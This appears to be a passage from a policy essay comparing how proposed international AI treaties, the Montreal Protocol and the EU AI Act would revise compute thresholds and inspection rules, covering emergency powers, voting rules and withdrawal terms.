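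The review conference, held every three years, has no powers of its own. The ordinary Conference has the same members, meets more often and controls the budget. That leaves the review with broader questions, such as whether the limits still prevent what they are meant to and whether the Director-General has used the emergency power well. It could also consider a new kind of AI that needs few specialised chips. The draft's notes expect that such a development would require an update to the treaty, and they acknowledge that even three years may be too long. They also credit the NPT's review conferences with adapting that treaty, although the IAEA's Board and staff made the changes to inspections.

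### Two drafts that give the decision to others

Scher and colleagues use much of the same text in their draft agreement but give the power to fewer governments. Their Executive Council starts with only two members, the United States and China, and each can veto any decision. No conference of all the parties has powers of its own. Only the Council can amend the agreement, by consensus, though other parties may recommend amendments. The Director-General has the same 30-day emergency power, but a change then needs the approval of both governments. The Council must invite all parties to a review conference every three years.

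The Council is small so that it can make changes quickly, since fewer governments have to agree. Its membership also reflects which countries have the most advanced AI. The drawback is that a country such as France or India would accept inspections under rules it could not vote on.

Scher and colleagues also add a list of permitted training techniques. Any training run above 10²² FLOP may use only techniques on the list, and inspectors from both the United States and China must approve the run in writing before it starts. A new technique is banned from these runs until the agreement's technical body adds it to the list. A slow decision therefore delays companies, rather than leaving a gap in the rules as it usually would.

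The Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which Scholefield and colleagues proposed in March 2025, would have AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, set the threshold, revise it and decide how to calculate it. The proposal's list of provisions includes no voting rule for the institutes, no amendment procedure and no review conference. This would work while the institutes agreed, but the American and Chinese institutes answer to different governments, and the proposal does not cover what would happen if they chose different thresholds.

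### If a new training method made the threshold too high

*Article IV* of the book's draft bans training above 10²⁴ FLOP and requires advance reporting from 10²², the same limits as in Scher and colleagues' agreement. If a company found a training method that cut the computation needed for any given model to a tenth, the agency would have to lower these limits to 10²³ and 10²¹ to cover the same models.

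The Secretariat would first have to learn about the method. It would have a good chance of this if the company uses the method in a reportable run, because the report must include all the training code. Staff can also test the finished models and notice that they are more capable than their size suggests. If the company uses the method only in runs below 10²² FLOP, the agency would depend on whistleblowers and intelligence from governments.

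| When | Who acts | Vote needed | Who could stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| At once, if monitoring shows worrying abilities | The agency pauses all reported runs of this kind | None | The Director-General |
| At once | The Director-General lowers the limits | None | Nobody for 30 days |
| Within 30 days | The Council confirms the new limits | A majority of members voting | Eight opponents, or six members who stay away |

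The last row follows from the Council's quorum. Ten of its 15 members must be present, so six can prevent a vote by staying away. The new limits would then lapse on day 30. If only ten attend and all vote, six votes can confirm the change. No permanent member has a veto, so the Council could outvote the United States or China on a limit that applies to their own companies.

A Director-General who did nothing could be a bigger obstacle, because the Secretariat proposes technical changes and the draft gives the Council no clear power to start one itself. The Council could recall the Director-General, but only by a two-thirds majority.

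Even with the Council's support, lowering the compute limits would not be enough. The draft lets people keep groups of chips outside monitored facilities if their combined computing power is at most that of 16 Nvidia H100s. At full speed, 16 H100s would take about two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. If the limit were lowered to 10²³, they would reach it in about 73 days. To make an illegal run take two years again, the agency would have to cut the allowance to fewer than two H100s.

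The Director-General can also make that change immediately, but inspectors could not enforce it right away. The draft gives governments 120 days after the treaty takes effect to find their chip clusters and move them into declared facilities. Finding much smaller clusters would probably take longer. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, so at that price two would cost about $60,000, which many universities and small companies could afford. The new limit could be law for months before anyone could check compliance, and the emergency power would expire long before then unless the Council acted.

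Scher and colleagues' draft would deal with part of the problem automatically, because the new method would not be on the list of permitted techniques. The Director-General would still have to lower the limits to catch smaller runs, and after 30 days either the United States or China could end the change. The country whose company invented the method would be the most likely to object. Under the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, the institutes would act, but the proposal gives them no deadline.

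### How the ozone treaty tightens its limits

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, has a procedure that falls between amending the treaty and delegating the decision to another body. Under Article 6, the parties must assess their control measures at least every four years, and they convene panels of experts at least a year beforehand. Article 2(9) then lets them adjust the limits on chemicals that the treaty already lists. The secretariat circulates a proposed adjustment at least six months before the meeting that decides on it. If the parties cannot reach consensus, they can adopt it by a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both the developing countries and the other countries voting.

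An adjustment binds every party without ratification or a right to opt out, normally six months after the official notification. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the governments that ratify it.

The parties used both procedures at their London meeting in June 1990. They adjusted the limits on the CFCs already listed, replacing a planned 50 percent cut with a full phase-out by 2000. The adjustment took effect for every party in March 1991. They also adopted an amendment that added other chemicals, such as carbon tetrachloride. It took effect in August 1992, 17 months after the adjustment, and only for the governments that had ratified it.

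An AI agreement could copy this distinction. Lowering a compute threshold is like tightening the limit on a listed chemical, since everyone has already accepted a limit, while counting a new kind of computation is more like adding a chemical to the list. The double majority could also be useful, because requiring majorities of both the countries with large AI data centres and the rest would stop either group from imposing its preferences on the other.

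An AI agreement would need a much shorter timetable. With the two six-month periods, an adjustment normally takes at least a year from proposal to effect, and the expert assessment comes before that. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, points out that ozone depletion was slow and roughly linear, while AI development is fast and exponential. Expert panels for AI would probably have to report at least once a year.

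The protocol is also a better model for revising thresholds than for revising inspections. Its adjustments change how much of a chemical a country may make or use, and the parties check this mainly through data that governments report. An adjustment passed by other parties' votes does not require a government to admit inspectors to a new kind of site.

### Has the EU changed its compute threshold?

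The EU has already delegated the kind of decision that an AI agreement would need. Under Article 51 of its AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", which brings extra duties for its developer. The European Commission must change the threshold when necessary to keep up with technology, including better algorithms and more efficient hardware. It does so through a delegated act, which lets it alter the less essential parts of a law without a new round of legislation.

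Under Article 97 of the Act, the Commission must consult experts from the member states before it adopts a delegated act. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU, which represents the national governments, then have three months to object, and either can extend this by another three. If neither objects, the change takes effect. Either can also revoke the Commission's power to adopt delegated acts. That power lasts five years from August 2024 and renews automatically unless the Parliament or the Council opposes it.

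The Commission had not used this power by 27 July 2026, and the Act still had its original threshold. It had been under pressure to change the threshold for at least a year. France and Germany wanted it raised to reduce the burden on their companies, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*. Yoshua Bengio, an AI researcher who has warned about the technology's risks, was among the experts who supported a revision. An internal Commission note listed a review of the threshold among its priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). But in April the Commission still had not committed to a change, though dozens of models were expected to pass the threshold within months, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming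 test*.

The Act requires the Commission to act "when necessary" but sets no date by which it must decide whether a change is necessary. No hostile government was blocking the Commission, but it had a reason to hesitate, because companies want predictable rules. An AI agreement could have the same problem if it let a secretariat revise a threshold but did not require regular decisions. A better clause would make the Director-General publish a decision every six months, with reasons, even if the decision was to leave the threshold unchanged.

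The EU's technical standards are another warning about delegation, because they show that technical bodies can be slow even when diplomats are not involved. In May 2023, the Commission asked two European standards bodies to write standards for high-risk AI systems by April 2025. They missed that deadline and then an extended one in August 2025. The first standard appeared in October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline, and the delay was one reason lawmakers postponed the rules for those systems.

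The Act does have a useful safeguard against an outdated threshold. The Commission can apply the extra duties to a model below the threshold if it judges the model's abilities or impact equivalent to those of models above it. An AI agreement could similarly let inspectors examine a suspicious training run below the reporting limit, so that they could act while governments debated the limit itself.

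However, changing a number is easier than verifying compliance with it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that the EU relied on companies' own figures for training computation and had no independent technical way to check them. The EU's experience is therefore a better guide to delegating changes to a threshold than to delegating changes to an inspection method.

### Four ways to avoid a long wait

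The simplest option is to hold conferences more often. Scholefield and colleagues describe an earlier proposal that the parties meet at least once a year to review the threshold. They also report that other researchers argued for revising thresholds as often as every couple of months. Yearly meetings would shorten the average wait for a revision unless the same government blocked every one, but diplomats could hardly hold a full conference every two months.

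Another option is to call a conference when a specified event occurs, such as a test in which a model trained with less than 10²² FLOP matches one trained with 10²⁴. In 2018, the OPCW's members took a major decision at a special session within a month of the request for it. But governments would still need a voting rule that let them reach a decision once they met.

Choosing a good trigger is also hard. Finke writes that conditions for relaxing limits on AI tend to measure risk less accurately when they are easy to verify. Anyone willing to cause an AI accident, for example, could manipulate a condition based on accidents. Similarly, a company could avoid tighter inspections by training its models to do badly on the test used as the trigger. It would be safer to let either a test result or a request from a third of the parties start the process.

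Rules can also lapse unless the parties renew them. Finke recommends this for an AI agreement as a whole, with an initial term of five years. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits. If the parties could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. Finke recognises that developers who expected the limits to end could spend the final months preparing to expand, and that lobbyists would know when to apply pressure.

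The main problem with giving inspection rules an ordinary expiry date is that they lapse if the parties disagree, so a government that dislikes inspections only has to refuse to renew them. The drafters could instead make the rules tighten automatically unless the parties decide otherwise. For example, the compute threshold could fall tenfold every year, in line with Epoch AI's best guess for how fast the computation needed to train a given model is falling. Opponents of tighter limits would then have to win support for a change, and could not keep an old threshold in place just by blocking a vote. The schedule might be badly wrong, but the parties could correct it once a year.

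Of these options, only standing delegation with later review can respond within days, but it is also the most exposed to misuse and to the inertia the EU has shown. The best arrangement would probably combine it with a default schedule that covers the expected decline. The Director-General would deal with surprises, and the parties would review both at their yearly meeting.

### Would governments accept rules they had not approved?

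The main objection to delegation is that governments will not let inspectors into sensitive sites under rules that somebody else can change. Finke expects states to see even an expert council's verdict on AI risk as a limit on their sovereignty, and so recommends that the new organisation only propose conditions and leave the parties to agree on them. The notes to the book's draft also acknowledge that political leaders may hesitate to give technical experts so much power.

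The book's draft treaty makes the objection stronger than it needs to be. It treats anyone who breaks the training limits without authorisation as trying to build superintelligence, and if there is credible evidence of this, other parties may respond with cyberattacks or military strikes as a last resort. A Council majority could therefore turn a country's existing AI project into possible grounds for an attack by lowering a limit. Few governments with advanced AI companies would agree to that. The treaty could avoid the problem by giving parties a fixed period to comply with a new limit before a breach could count as evidence of hostile intent.

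One reply to the objection is to limit the delegated power. The draft already confines the emergency power to three subjects and 30 days. It could also limit the size of a change, for example by letting the Director-General lower a threshold by at most a factor of ten before the Conference next meets. The initial threshold would still be contentious. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for AI agreements. Only four specify thresholds, and the bans in those four start at levels ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. If governments disagree as widely, they may care more about who can change the threshold than about its initial value.

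Limits on changing methods between conferences should depend on what a change would require of governments. OPCW and IAEA staff have changed their methods without every government's consent when the changes needed no new rights of access. An AI inspectorate could probably get similar freedom to change thresholds, sample sizes and tests. Freedom to install new devices in data centres or interview more staff without asking governments first would be much harder to get.

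Some of the most useful AI inspection methods would require such access, so delegation could not cover everything. The parties could reduce the problem by agreeing in advance on broad rights of access. For example, they could agree on a right to install approved monitoring devices and let the secretariat decide which devices to approve, so that they would not have to consent to each one.

A right to opt out would make delegation easier to accept, but it would be dangerous for the central rules. If the United States or China could ignore a lower threshold, the other would have little reason to follow it. An opt-out would work better for verification methods. A government that distrusted a particular device could refuse it if it accepted another check that gave inspectors equally good information.

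A country can also opt out by withdrawing from the agreement altogether, and the proposals set very different terms for this. Finke recommends four months' notice, so that parties could respond if a country outside the agreement started to catch up. Four months is about how long the fastest construction of a leading AI data centre has taken so far. The book's draft requires 12 months' notice, and the departing country must give up or disable its larger chip clusters. A government bound by the draft's terms has good reason to be careful about what it delegates.

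Governments could also keep the right to confirm or reverse a change. Under the EU's rules, a change takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects, while under the book's draft, an emergency change lapses unless the Council approves it. The EU's default is better suited to tightening a limit, because a deadlock would not cancel the change. The parties should have to approve any loosening of a limit before it takes effect, since a mistake could be much harder to undo.

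The full Conference would be a better place for this than the Council alone, because most parties would have no seat on a 15-member Council. Letting the Conference reverse the Council's decisions by majority vote at its next yearly meeting would give those parties a say without slowing down the first response. A review conference could then look at several years of decisions and widen or narrow the Council's power.

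None of these replies would satisfy a government that wanted a veto, and the United States and China would probably want one. Giving them a veto, as Scher and colleagues do, may be necessary to get them to join. If they have one, the length of the emergency period becomes crucial. Thirty days is very little time to test a new training method, share the results and persuade a reluctant government. Six months would be more realistic, but both countries would then have to trust the Director-General much more.

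### How far governments had got by late 2026

Governments do not appear to have considered yet who could revise verification methods. In July 2026, Finke said efforts towards an international agreement to limit AI were still at a very early stage. Researchers had mostly worked on the restrictions and paid little attention to how parties would later relax or end them.

The November 2026 talks on autonomous weapons did not reach the question either. Researchers and campaigners wrote all the detailed revision clauses for AI, and no government has yet had to decide whether to accept one.
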